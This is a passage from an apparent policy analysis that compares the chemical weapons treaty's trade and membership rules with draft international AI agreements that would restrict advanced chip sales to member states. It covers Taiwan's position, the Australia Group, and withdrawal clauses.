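The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further and admitted Taiwan as a full member. Membership is open to any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, even if it is not a state. Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei* page lists Taiwan's filings under that name, including its regulations on the substances covered by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

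### What a copied clause would do to chips

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's AI processors. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (below 10 nanometres) in 2019 and 69 percent in 2022, with South Korea holding nearly all the rest. Taiwan's share of AI processors is probably higher than 69 percent, because Nvidia and most of its rivals rely on TSMC. However, TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

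Suppose an AI treaty listed these chips and copied the Schedule 2 rule, which bans purchases from non-members as well as sales to them. Nvidia would break the rule by taking delivery of a processor that it designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan, and so would a customer in any other member state that bought directly from Taiwan. Members hardly noticed the customer they lost through the ban on thiodiglycol, but a ban on Taiwanese chips would cut them off from their main supplier. Countries that wanted the best chips would then have a strong reason to stay out of the treaty.

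A clause modelled on Schedule 3 would do less harm, because it would require no certificate for purchases and members could keep buying from TSMC. Taiwan's existing offices could certify any finished chips that members sent to the island, for instance for assembly into servers. But the clause would not limit what TSMC sold to other non-members, and stopping such sales would be the treaty's main purpose. The treaty would therefore have to bind Taiwan's exports somehow. Taiwan already has the administrative system for this, since integrated circuits made up 93 percent of its exports of controlled high-tech goods in 2015, according to Hanham and colleagues.

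### Possible fixes, and China's likely objections

The fixes below are extrapolated from the chemical, nuclear and trade cases. China has not been asked to accept any of them for chips, so its objections are inferred from its conduct in other organisations.

Taiwan's admission would depend largely on whether China is a member of the treaty. The United States and its allies could admit Taiwan to their own treaty on any terms they liked, though China would then be less likely to join. If China were already a member, admitting Taiwan would require its consent, particularly if the members decided by consensus, as they mostly do in the OPCW. China is quick to defend its position on Taiwan at the OPCW. In a statement to the Executive Council, China (2026) accused Japan's prime minister of crossing "the red line of China's sovereignty" with remarks about the island.

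Taiwan, the United States and the new treaty's inspectorate could sign a special protocol, a three-way agreement like the one for nuclear inspections. The nuclear agreement grew out of existing American inspections, and the suppliers of TSMC's machines and design software could similarly demand inspections as a condition of sale. China would probably object that an agreement signed by Taipei treats Taiwan as a state. The nuclear agreement is a weak answer to that objection because it was already in place when China joined the IAEA in 1984.

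Taiwan proposed a similar agreement for chemicals in 2001. American officials replied that the nuclear model probably would not fit, because the CWC is a security treaty and the OPCW works by consensus. The security objection is odd, since nuclear safeguards also concern security. Consensus was the real difficulty, and the officials advised Taiwan to reach an understanding with Beijing first. The Canadians were more encouraging. They pointed out that the OPCW is not a UN body and can do what its members decide, though China is a member and could block consensus.

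China might prefer to make the agreement itself. In 2005 it signed a secret memorandum with the World Health Organization that referred to "Taiwan, China". *Cables show US' role in WHO-China MOU* (Shih, 2011) reports that American diplomats helped with the negotiations and repeatedly urged Taiwan not to publish the text. Taiwan would be very unlikely to accept such terms for its most important industry.

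The treaty could admit Taiwan as a **"participating economy"** by borrowing the WTO's formula, which opens membership to customs territories as well as states. China already belongs to the WTO alongside Taiwan on those terms, so this is the easiest status to defend. But China Daily's *Q&A* (2025) sets out Beijing's view that Taiwan cannot be a formal member of organisations reserved for sovereign states, and China would probably argue that a treaty limiting AI falls into that category.

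The regime might invite Taiwan as an observer instead. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly that way from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after a party that Beijing distrusts won power in Taipei. Even before then, when relations were friendlier, a Chinese official told American diplomats that China was "hesitant" to give Taiwan international space, according to a cable reported in the Taipei Times (September 2011). Members could not let their chip supply depend on an invitation that China might block the following year.

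Members could allow trade with any economy that follows the rules, whatever its legal status. Advisers at the Heritage Foundation told Chen's delegation that the United States had done this under the Montreal Protocol when it published a notice that Taiwan was complying and lifted its ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with the island. China could block such a finding if all the members had to approve it. Letting each member decide for itself would give China less to object to, but any member could declare its friends compliant.

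**Certified territories.** *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation of the Chemical* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes how Hong Kong and Macao have their own chemical rules and send their declarations to the OPCW through Beijing. China would presumably welcome the same arrangement for Taiwan, but Taipei would refuse because Beijing would then see what TSMC produced and for whom. If Taiwan reported directly to the inspectorate, China would object, as it would to a special protocol.

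**Certified firms.** The inspectorate could instead make contracts with chip makers. Members would buy only from certified plants, and a certified company would promise not to supply buyers that the treaty excludes. TSMC would have a strong reason to sign, since most of its customers are in countries likely to be members. A contract with a company implies nothing about Taiwan's status, so China would probably object only to the name on the documents and to official contacts with Taipei.

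This looks like the most workable fix, especially combined with recognition of conduct, but the contracts would still need the support of Taiwan's government, because inspectors could not enter a plant without the government's permission. Taiwan would also need stiffer penalties. In 2017 the maximum fine for a criminal breach of its export controls was NT$1.5 million (about US$45,000), although offenders could also go to prison for up to five years.

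Members would have to write the exception into the treaty at the start. Chen suggested in 2001 that Taiwan might let OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants to try to get the Schedule 2 ban lifted. Twenty-five years later, American rules still class Taiwan as a non-member.

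## The Australia Group: export controls that treaty members still faced

Joining the CWC would not free Taiwan, or any other country, from every foreign control on chemicals. The Australia Group, whose control lists Taiwan copied in 1998, is an informal club of supplier states that has coordinated export controls on weapon ingredients since 1985. Its members kept these controls when the CWC came into force in 1997 and apply them to buyers in treaty countries as well as outsiders.

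### Iraq's suppliers

In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Abe (2015) reports in *Contemporary Challenge of Chemical Non-Proliferation and International Law* that UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War identified 207 companies from 21 countries that had helped build Iraq's chemical weapons capability.

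Several governments responded to the 1984 finding by requiring licences to export certain chemicals. But their rules differed, and buyers tried to exploit the differences. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, Australia proposed in April 1985 that these governments harmonise their controls, leading to a first meeting in Brussels that June. The group began with 15 states and the European Commission. It tightened its controls after it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s. In 1991 it expanded its controls to cover biological weapons. It now has 42 member countries and the European Union.

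### A club without a treaty

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) gives the fullest account of how the group works. Australia chairs it permanently, and a few officials in the Australian foreign ministry run its secretariat. The members meet once a year, usually in Paris, and decide everything by consensus. The group has no treaty of its own and no inspectors. Each government writes the group's common lists into its own law and decides every licence application itself.

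The Australia Group has five control lists. One covers ingredients for chemical weapons, and another covers equipment for chemical plants, with the related software and technology. The other three cover biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The CWC's trade rules for non-members apply only to chemicals, so they don't cover equipment such as a corrosion-resistant reactor, which the group does control.

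Even for chemicals, the group's list overlaps only partly with the CWC's schedules. Sodium fluoride, an ingredient of many toothpastes, can also supply the fluorine in sarin. It is on the group's list but on none of the schedules. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 12 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had obtained sodium fluoride through a front company. Export controls do not cover purchases within a country, but a foreign government could use the chemical in the same way.

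The group also changes its lists far more often than CWC members change the schedules. It agreed updates at both its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Updates are easier to agree because only like-minded suppliers have to approve them.

Members also tell each other about the sales they refuse. Suppose Germany denies a licence for a reactor because it distrusts the buyer, who then turns to a Japanese manufacturer. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, Japan should consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale. Japan may still approve it, but the buyer cannot count on finding a supplier that doesn't know about the refusal. Members keep their refusal notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often they refuse a sale or whether their reasons are good.

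Every member of the Australia Group belongs to the CWC, but 151 CWC members are outside the group. Brazil is one of them, so an American shipment of thiodiglycol there may need a licence.

### The quarrel over Articles I and XI

When the CWC was new, non-aligned states argued that Article XI, which promises freer chemical trade among members, ruled out such barriers. As Zanders and French explain their reasoning, the treaty already controls the chemicals that pose the greatest risk, so suppliers need no additional controls, especially against countries that have accepted the treaty's obligations. On this reading, a country that gives up chemical weapons and admits inspectors has done enough to be treated as an ordinary customer.

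Iran has been among the most persistent advocates of this view, and its history gives the complaint some force. Iraq's chemical attacks on Iranians prompted the group's creation. Iran then joined the treaty, but the group's controls still applied to it. Suppliers see the history differently because Iran declared under the treaty that it had once had a chemical weapons production facility, and the Australia Group (2026) still names Iran, along with Russia and North Korea, as a country whose activities cause concern.

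The suppliers rely on Article I, which forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. Because "anyone" includes other members, a government that sells a reactor to a buyer it suspects of making nerve agents could break the treaty even if the buyer's country has joined. The treaty doesn't specify how careful a seller must be, so the suppliers conclude that each government may judge for itself.

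Experience supports them on one important point, that suppliers cannot treat membership as proof of good faith. Libya joined in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new authorities reported chemical weapons that his government had never declared. Syria joined in 2013, and in May 2026 the head of the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions and chemicals from the Assad government's programme.

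The OPCW's comparison of members' trade declarations also gives suppliers little reassurance. Abe reports that about 68 percent of the figures for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals were mismatched from the treaty's entry into force to the end of 2012. Some members also reported selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members after the ban, including 6.16 tonnes in two cases between 2008 and 2012.

I think the suppliers have the better case when they refuse a particular buyer on good evidence.

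 Refusing to supply a suspected weapons programme is hardly "incompatible" with a ban on chemical weapons, which is the test that Article XI sets.

Suppliers are not necessarily free to refuse whomever they like. In its guidelines, the Australia Group promises not to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons, but this protects very little trade, because almost anything on the group's control lists could contribute. Thiodiglycol, for example, can always be made into mustard gas. How much legitimate trade the controls obstruct therefore depends on how each government uses its discretion, and outsiders can't check this because refusals are confidential. A refused country also can't easily get a ruling, because the Chemical Weapons Convention sends disputes between members to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

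### Senate Condition 7

Some American opponents of the CWC read Article XI much as Iran did. During the 1997 ratification fight, Jon Kyl of Arizona told the Senate that Articles X and XI would probably force the United States to lift its trade restrictions on Iran. He praised the Australia Group's restrictions as the best way to deal with countries outside the treaty and called for the two articles to be renegotiated (Congressional Record, 1997).

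The Clinton administration instead accepted Condition 7, one of the 28 conditions that the Senate attached when it approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reproduces the certification that President Clinton then sent to Congress. It states that:

- nothing in the treaty obliges the United States to weaken its export controls;
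- American restrictions on chemical trade are fully compatible with the treaty, including Article XI;
- members may keep or impose export controls, alone or together, "for foreign policy or national security reasons";
- every Australia Group member had confirmed that the group's measures were compatible with the treaty, and had promised to maintain them against countries outside the group.

The third point goes well beyond the argument from Article I. Refusing a sale on suspicion of a weapons programme carries out the treaty, but a government that refuses for foreign policy reasons may simply be putting pressure on a rival. Developing countries feared this kind of refusal, and the United States had now claimed a right to it.

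Condition 7 also required the president to block any attempt within the group to take a contrary position, and to report each year on whether the group's controls remained effective. In a letter to the Senate majority leader, Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other members used Article XI to justify chemical sales that made it impossible to certify the group as effective.

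The CWC does not allow reservations to its articles, so the condition records how the United States reads the treaty and does not bind anyone else. But it left American diplomats with little to offer in later talks on Article XI. The yearly reports continued, and in 2019 the US State Department again assured Congress, in its *Certification Related to Condition 7(C)(i) of Senate Executive Resolution 75 (1997)*, that the group's members were maintaining their controls.

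### From the review conferences to the United Nations

CWC members have discussed Article XI at their review conferences, held about every five years, without settling the dispute. At the 2013 conference, where Iran spoke for itself, the Non-Aligned Movement and China, members undertook to review their national rules on chemical trade, which the treaty had already required for 16 years. They also reaffirmed that no member may use another international agreement to pursue an aim inconsistent with the CWC. Suppliers could easily accept that wording because the Australia Group has no founding agreement.

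The OPCW's report of the conference does not mention the group or export controls in its 13 paragraphs on Article XI. Many of the measures it recommends concern training, such as laboratory skills courses, online courses and an alumni association for a training programme. Members could agree on these without deciding whether a supplier may refuse a sale. The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 ended without an agreed final report, largely because of disputes over chemical weapons use in Syria, so the 2013 text is the last that a review conference adopted by consensus.

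UN Security Council Resolution 1540 strengthened the suppliers' position. From 2004 it required every state to have effective export controls, and most countries that introduced them drew on the Australia Group's lists, directly or through the European Union's. A government that has adopted the lists can still object to how others use them, but it can't easily argue that export controls are illegitimate in themselves.

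China revived the wider argument at the UN General Assembly with resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which the Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024. All three express concern about "undue" restrictions on trade for peaceful purposes, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. No Australia Group member voted for any of them. Brockmann attributes their wide support partly to developing countries' older grievances about sanctions and refused licences. Australia was still defending the group's lists at the OPCW in March 2026, saying they struck "the appropriate balance" (Australia 2026).

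### India joins the suppliers

India had long criticised supplier groups as clubs that kept technology from developing countries. It was an original member of the CWC, and on joining it declared a chemical weapons stockpile it had previously denied having. It had destroyed the stockpile by 2009, but this did not exempt it from the Australia Group's export controls. India joined the group in January 2018, and Mexico was the only other country to have joined since 2007.

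India had by then become a large chemical exporter and was seeking, with American support, to join all four main supplier groups. China opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but had no vote in the Australia Group because it is not a member. By July 2025 India was explaining its export controls to Singapore, a guest at the group's annual meeting, according to the Australia Group (2025).

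India has not entirely changed sides. It abstained on all three of China's resolutions and still belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. In March, Uganda delivered the Non-Aligned Movement and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* (2026) to the OPCW's Executive Council, formally in India's name too.

Few countries can join the group as India did. An applicant must make, export or tranship the listed goods and have effective export controls. Every member must also agree to admit it. Other countries can declare that they will follow the group's rules, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. In return they get briefings and some help, but no vote and no guarantee of membership. Kazakhstan voted for all three of China's resolutions.

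### What membership buys

If suppliers may still refuse a member, joining the CWC replaces an automatic ban on Schedule 2 chemicals with a decision on each sale. This is valuable to a country that suppliers trust, such as Brazil. Iran gains much less, because a supplier that distrusts it can still refuse the sale. The trade incentive is therefore weakest for the governments that other members most want to join.

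If suppliers could not refuse sales to members, a government could join in order to buy what it needed for a secret programme. No member has withdrawn from the CWC over the Australia Group's controls, although several Central African governments that had stressed Article XI when they signed the treaty had strong reservations about the group continuing its work.

An agreement on AI chips would face the same choice, and its drafters could settle more of the question in the text. They might allow a member to refuse to sell to another member only for reasons connected with the agreement, require it to explain the refusal to the inspectorate in confidence, and have the refusal expire after a fixed period unless the supplier renewed it. Suppliers would probably resist even these limits, because explaining a refusal can expose the intelligence behind it. The drafters would also have to reconcile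 the limits with existing American chip controls, and the Senate could well demand another Condition 7.

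## Draft AI agreements that would sell chips only to members

Since 2023 researchers have written several plans for AI agreements that would keep advanced chips from non-members. Some plans would start with the United States and its allies, which dominate the supply of chips, and would probably leave China out at first. Others need both the United States and China as founders and would use chip sales to bring in everyone else. The plans also differ on how a country qualifies to buy. Under the CWC, a country only has to have joined, while under several of the AI plans it would also have to obey the rules.

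### Starting with certified countries or allies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects. To be certified, a country would have to regulate civilian AI to an agreed international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, so the penalty could cover both buying and selling, as the CWC's does for Schedule 2 chemicals. The import rule would be much harder to apply, because customs officers can recognise a crate of chips but can't tell whether a company used AI to design a shirt.

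In the milder version of the plan, each certified country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, so one willing supplier could sell to everybody the others had refused. The stronger version closes this gap by requiring countries to write the restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest a ban on chip exports to uncertified countries as one such condition. A supplier that sold to uncertified countries anyway would risk losing its own certification. The CWC is less strict, since members that sold Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members did not lose their own right to buy.

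*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement built around the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems in their territory, share the benefits of safe ones, and stop non-members from undercutting these two commitments, with export controls as one of the main tools. The plan lists more kinds of goods to withhold than any of the others. Controls would begin with chips and chip-making equipment and could later extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that a model learns in training, which are all that someone with enough chips needs to run it).

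It also offers members the most in return. Countries could choose among subsidised access to advanced models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. The countries that gain most from AI would have to pay for this. The CWC's Article XI is less specific about what members would receive. But O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what a fair scheme would look like, and that many in poorer countries feel let down by benefit-sharing under earlier regimes such as the IAEA's.

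Most states willing to accept the whole package could join, although O'Keefe does not settle whether membership should be limited to democracies. China is a larger difficulty because it is trying to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. O'Keefe concedes that if it succeeds, the plan would be "seriously weakened" unless China was admitted.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety rules for advanced AI and monitor whether governments enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of leading chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. This copies the nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards.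 If a country failed, members would reassess it once it complied.

The rule would cover only the newest data-center chips and the very advanced machines needed to make them. Belfield and several co-authors earlier estimated that such chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Few countries would have to take part for the ban to work, because most of the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

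The ban would come last, after three phases of preparation. Suppliers would first give each leading chip a unique number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Because chips can carry serial numbers, unlike a chemical such as phosgene, the registry should avoid many of the mismatches common in the CWC's trade declarations. Auditors would then check the records at random. Next, manufacturers would build in features that confirm a chip's location or stop it working unless someone renews its permission.

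Belfield also expects China to stay outside the agency at first because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. But a Secure Chips Agreement would at least specify how China could end the ban, which the 2024 controls did not.

### Starting with the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want to stop governments and companies from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think a halt would fail if either the United States or China stayed out, so their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes an Executive Council made up of the two countries, each with a veto.

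The draft's trade clause follows from its limits on training. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22. Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Members must therefore put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A non-member has not agreed to inspections, so nobody could check what it did with the chips. The clause sets three rules for sales:

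- for AI chips going to a member, the inspectorate normally approves the sale and tracks the chips;
- for chip-making equipment going to a member, the United States and China must both agree, after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement;
- for chips or equipment going to a non-member, the inspectorate normally refuses.

Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraws.

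Under this draft, the equipment rule would give the United States and China each a veto over sales of chip-making equipment, both between countries and within them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China could stop ASML from selling one to an American factory, and the United States could block a sale between two Chinese companies. Each might welcome this power over the other, but the Dutch and Japanese governments seem unlikely to give both a veto over their main exporters of chip-making equipment. The CWC has no such rule for chemical equipment.

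Sales of ordinary chips to non-members would also need permission if the chips were made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. The industry reached that level around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in most phones and many cars. An AI agreement with this clause would probably need an exemption for consumer goods, like the one the CWC's members adopted. Otherwise, the inspectorate would have to rule on shipments of laptops to non-members.

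In return, members mainly get the right to own and make AI chips without other countries acting against them. Besides barring chip sales to non-members, the draft allows "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, that appears to be building superintelligence. These would normally begin with sanctions but could extend to cyberattacks and air strikes on data centers.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its trade clause is nearly identical, but a new International Superintelligence Agency would apply it. The agency's 15-member council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. It would make most decisions by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could block an equipment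 sale alone. This structure is closer to the OPCW's and would probably appeal more to smaller countries, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would find it harder to accept.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee it. The trade rule, covered in a single sentence, is that members would use export controls to restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware. Members could also receive technical support in managing their AI systems. The proposal would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would also cap how fast a system may run.

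The trade rule can be so brief because Aguirre relies mostly on controls inside the chips. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. If that worked, it would matter less who bought the chips, because even a buyer outside the agreement could not use them for a banned training run. Belfield mentions a related compromise, in which members sell outsiders chips that cannot be linked into large clusters. Such chips would be most like Schedule 3 chemicals, which outsiders may buy on conditions.

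### The plans side by side

| Plan | What members withhold | From whom | What lifts the ban | What members get | Cloud access | If a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, for comparison | Schedule 2 chemicals | Non-members | Joining | Trade in these chemicals, and a promise of freer chemical trade | Does not arise | 90 days' notice, and no duty to return chemicals |
| Trager and colleagues | Specialised chips, and a market for goods that embody AI | Uncertified countries | A certificate | Access to certified countries' markets and chips | Main example is hardware | Presumably loses its certificate, so the bans apply |
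| O'Keefe | Chips and equipment, perhaps also model weights | Non-members | Joining and keeping the safety rules | Access to models, computing capacity, local help, cash | Members could restrict it | Expelled countries lose access, but no rule on returning chips |
| Belfield | Large quantities of leading chips, and advanced equipment | Countries not found compliant | A finding of compliance | Leading chips | Providers report large jobs, but no ban | Silent |
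| Scher and colleagues | AI chips and equipment; other advanced chips need permission | Non-members | Joining, but equipment needs case-by-case approval | The right to own and make chips under inspection | Allowed on monitored chips, with a ban as an option | 12 months' notice; chips and equipment removed or disabled |
| Aguirre | High-end hardware | Non-signatories | Signing | Technical support | Trade rule is silent | Outline is silent |

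### One order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) orders 10,000 H100s from Nvidia, and the UAE has not joined whichever agreement is in force. Belfield names the UAE as a large importer that still lacked effective rules for advanced AI in 2024. The order would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. By Scher and colleagues' calculations, a cluster of this size could reach their 10^24 limit in a little over a day.

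Under the milder version of the plan by Trager and colleagues, the American government can choose whether to allow the chips to be exported, but under the stronger version it must refuse or risk losing its own certificate.

O'Keefe's alliance would also refuse the order, though the essay doesn't specify how many chips would trigger the ban. The company might then try to rent the same chips in a member's data center, but members could block that too if they had extended the controls to cloud computing. The UAE could apply to join, but it is a monarchy, and O'Keefe leaves open whether the alliance would admit one.

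Under Belfield's agreement, American officials would check whether the International AI Agency had found the UAE compliant, and would refuse the export because the agency had not. The plan does not define a "large" quantity. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which governments had begun to require extra scrutiny in 2024, so this order presumably counts as large. Twenty orders of 500 chips might not, because the plan has no rule for adding orders together.

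It is less clear whether the company could sell if the UAE has joined the agency and is waiting for its first assessment. Belfield's main text requires a finding of compliance, so the company would have to wait. But Belfield's table of the four phases applies the ban to states "not participating" in the agency, which would let the sale go ahead at once. An agreement would have to specify which rule applies, since a first assessment could take years.

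Under the MIRI draft, Nvidia would need permission from the inspectorate, which would apply a presumption of denial. The draft does not state what could overcome that presumption. Splitting the order would not help, because the clause covers even a single chip. The buyer could still rent 10,000 H100s in a member country, where inspectors would check that it kept within the training limits. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban such rentals, but their text does not.

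If the UAE joined, it and the United States would both notify the inspectorate at least 14 days before the shipment. The inspectorate would normally approve the shipment and could send someone to watch the transfer. The chips would go into a declared facility. The UAE would get the chips but give up the freedom to use them as it liked, and that freedom may have been its reason for buying them.

Aguirre's outline is too short to settle the case. It would require members to restrict exports of high-end hardware, but it doesn't define the hardware or require a complete ban, so the American government would apply its own rules. If the UAE signed, its company could presumably buy chips with the remote controls built in.

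A buyer in a non-member country might order through a company in a member country and have the chips sent on. Belfield's registry would show who last held each chip and make that holder responsible if the chip disappeared. The MIRI draft requires notice and approval for every planned transfer, including transfers within a country, so a missing shipment should be discovered sooner. Both systems depend on members either inspecting their own companies honestly or letting foreign inspectors in.

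### Joining or complying

The CWC's membership test is easy to apply. An exporter of thiodiglycol can look up whether the buyer's country is a member, and no official has to judge how good a member it is. A government thinking of joining knows what it will gain and when. Other members can't use the treaty's trade rule to deny it that benefit because they dislike its foreign policy, although they may still block sales through their own export controls.

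A test of membership alone lets cheats through. Once Syria had joined the Convention, the Schedule 2 ban no longer applied to it, even though it was hiding part of its weapons programme. A certifying agency could have withdrawn Syria's certificate when inspectors found the gaps in its declarations. Certification also gives a government a reason to keep the rules after joining, since it can lose its chip supply at any time.

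It would also exclude many countries that mean no harm. If the CWC had limited trade to members with full national prohibitions, suppliers would have had to treat 55 members as outsiders in July 2024. A chip agreement might exclude fewer, because few countries buy leading chips in large quantities, but the governments with the weakest administrations would be the least likely to qualify.

Certification also needs a body that can judge compliance, and no AI body yet has the necessary powers. Belfield expects the agency to begin by checking whether companies have published the safety documents they promised, and to audit data centers only much later. The IAEA did not agree on its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Early certificates would therefore rest on little evidence, and suppliers would be tempted to judge countries by their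 alliances instead.

Belfield's rule would be hardest to apply to a major supplier. Read literally, it would stop TSMC from sending chips to Nvidia's American customers if the agency found the United States non-compliant. It is hard to imagine the agency making such a finding, or Taiwan acting on it. The nuclear treaty avoids this problem because it requires safeguards only on exports to states without nuclear weapons, but that exemption has caused a good deal of resentment.

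The MIRI draft combines both tests. Joining is normally enough to buy chips, and inspectors then continuously monitor how the buyer uses them. If a member breaks the rules, the Executive Council can make it give up hardware or can call for sanctions. But the Council acts only when the United States and China agree, so either could protect a friendly government. The *Tentative Draft* reduces this risk because its larger council votes by majority.

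An alliance could start soonest, because the supplier countries already work together on export controls. But a country outside the alliance may not be able to qualify by adopting safety rules. If O'Keefe's alliance admitted only democracies, the UAE would have to change its system of government to buy chips, and no trade penalty will make it do that. The ban would still stop it from buying chips, but would give it no reason to adopt safety rules. Taiwan is in a similar position under the CWC, which it supports but can't join.

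Drafters could reduce these problems by letting any member buy up to, say, a thousand chips a year and requiring a certificate for larger purchases. New members could then buy some chips immediately, and the agency could concentrate on the few countries able to train the largest models. Belfield's plan would allow this because its ban covers only large quantities.

### Leaving with the chips

A country can leave the CWC after 90 days' notice, and the treaty does not require it to return the chemicals it bought as a member. A chip agreement with the same terms would encourage governments to join, fill their data centers and leave. After a government left, inspectors would no longer see what it did with the chips.

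Belfield answers that leading chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within months or years. A country that left would lose access to new generations and soon fall behind. This argument is good if members mainly want to stay ahead of that country, but weaker if they fear a particular dangerous ability, because better methods let the same chips do more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, 10,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. The country would then be more dangerous than when it left, even though it had fallen further behind the leaders.

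The argument is weakest for MIRI's own agreement. The *Tentative Draft* would restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them. If members obeyed, new chips would improve slowly and a stockpile would keep its value for much longer. The draft would also restrict research on training methods, which should slow the threefold yearly gain, but a government that left the agreement could resume that research too.

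O'Keefe recognises that a country might accept shared chips and model weights and then defect with them. The essay calls for benefits that are robust to such a defection but does not design any. Of the benefits it lists, hosted computing capacity is clearly safer to share than model weights, because members can switch off capacity they host for another country but cannot recall weights once that country has a copy.

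Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed withdrawal terms. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or have them permanently disabled under supervision. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they could find in earlier treaties.

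The clause depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave. If that government wanted to build forbidden AI, it would have strong reason to keep its chips and expel the inspectors, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the training limit the next day. The draft mentions North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. In practice the clause would depend on the threat of sanctions or attack, which is far less credible against China or the United States than against a small country. The draft also does not suspend a departing power's vote, so China or the United States could apparently use its Executive Council veto to reject every proposed destination for its own chips.

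Strict exit terms could also put countries off joining. If Japan or the Netherlands joined and later left, it would have to surrender much of an industry that took decades to build. Their safest course might be to stay outside, keep their factories and rely on good relations with Washington, although the draft would then class them as non-members and cut off their supplies.

Controls that work without the help of a country that leaves the agreement would be more reliable. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or data centers in third countries that could seize them. They did not include these measures in the draft. They estimated in 2025 that chip controls strong enough to resist a capable government were still two to five years away, and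 chips already sold would need new parts or replacement.

Members could limit in advance how many chips a country has when it leaves. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that members can replace old chips and expand modestly without building up a reserve. The cap applies to all members in ordinary years, so unlike the withdrawal clause, it does not depend on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave.

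## American chip export controls and how a treaty would fit with them

None of these agreements is in force. For now, the American government decides who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and it has changed the rules several times since 2022. It can restrict even chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American export law also covers foreign goods made with American technology. A treaty would have to work alongside these controls or replace them. China is now drafting its own controls as well.

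### The first chip controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The rules define an advanced chip by its performance. The Netherlands and Japan coordinated with the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

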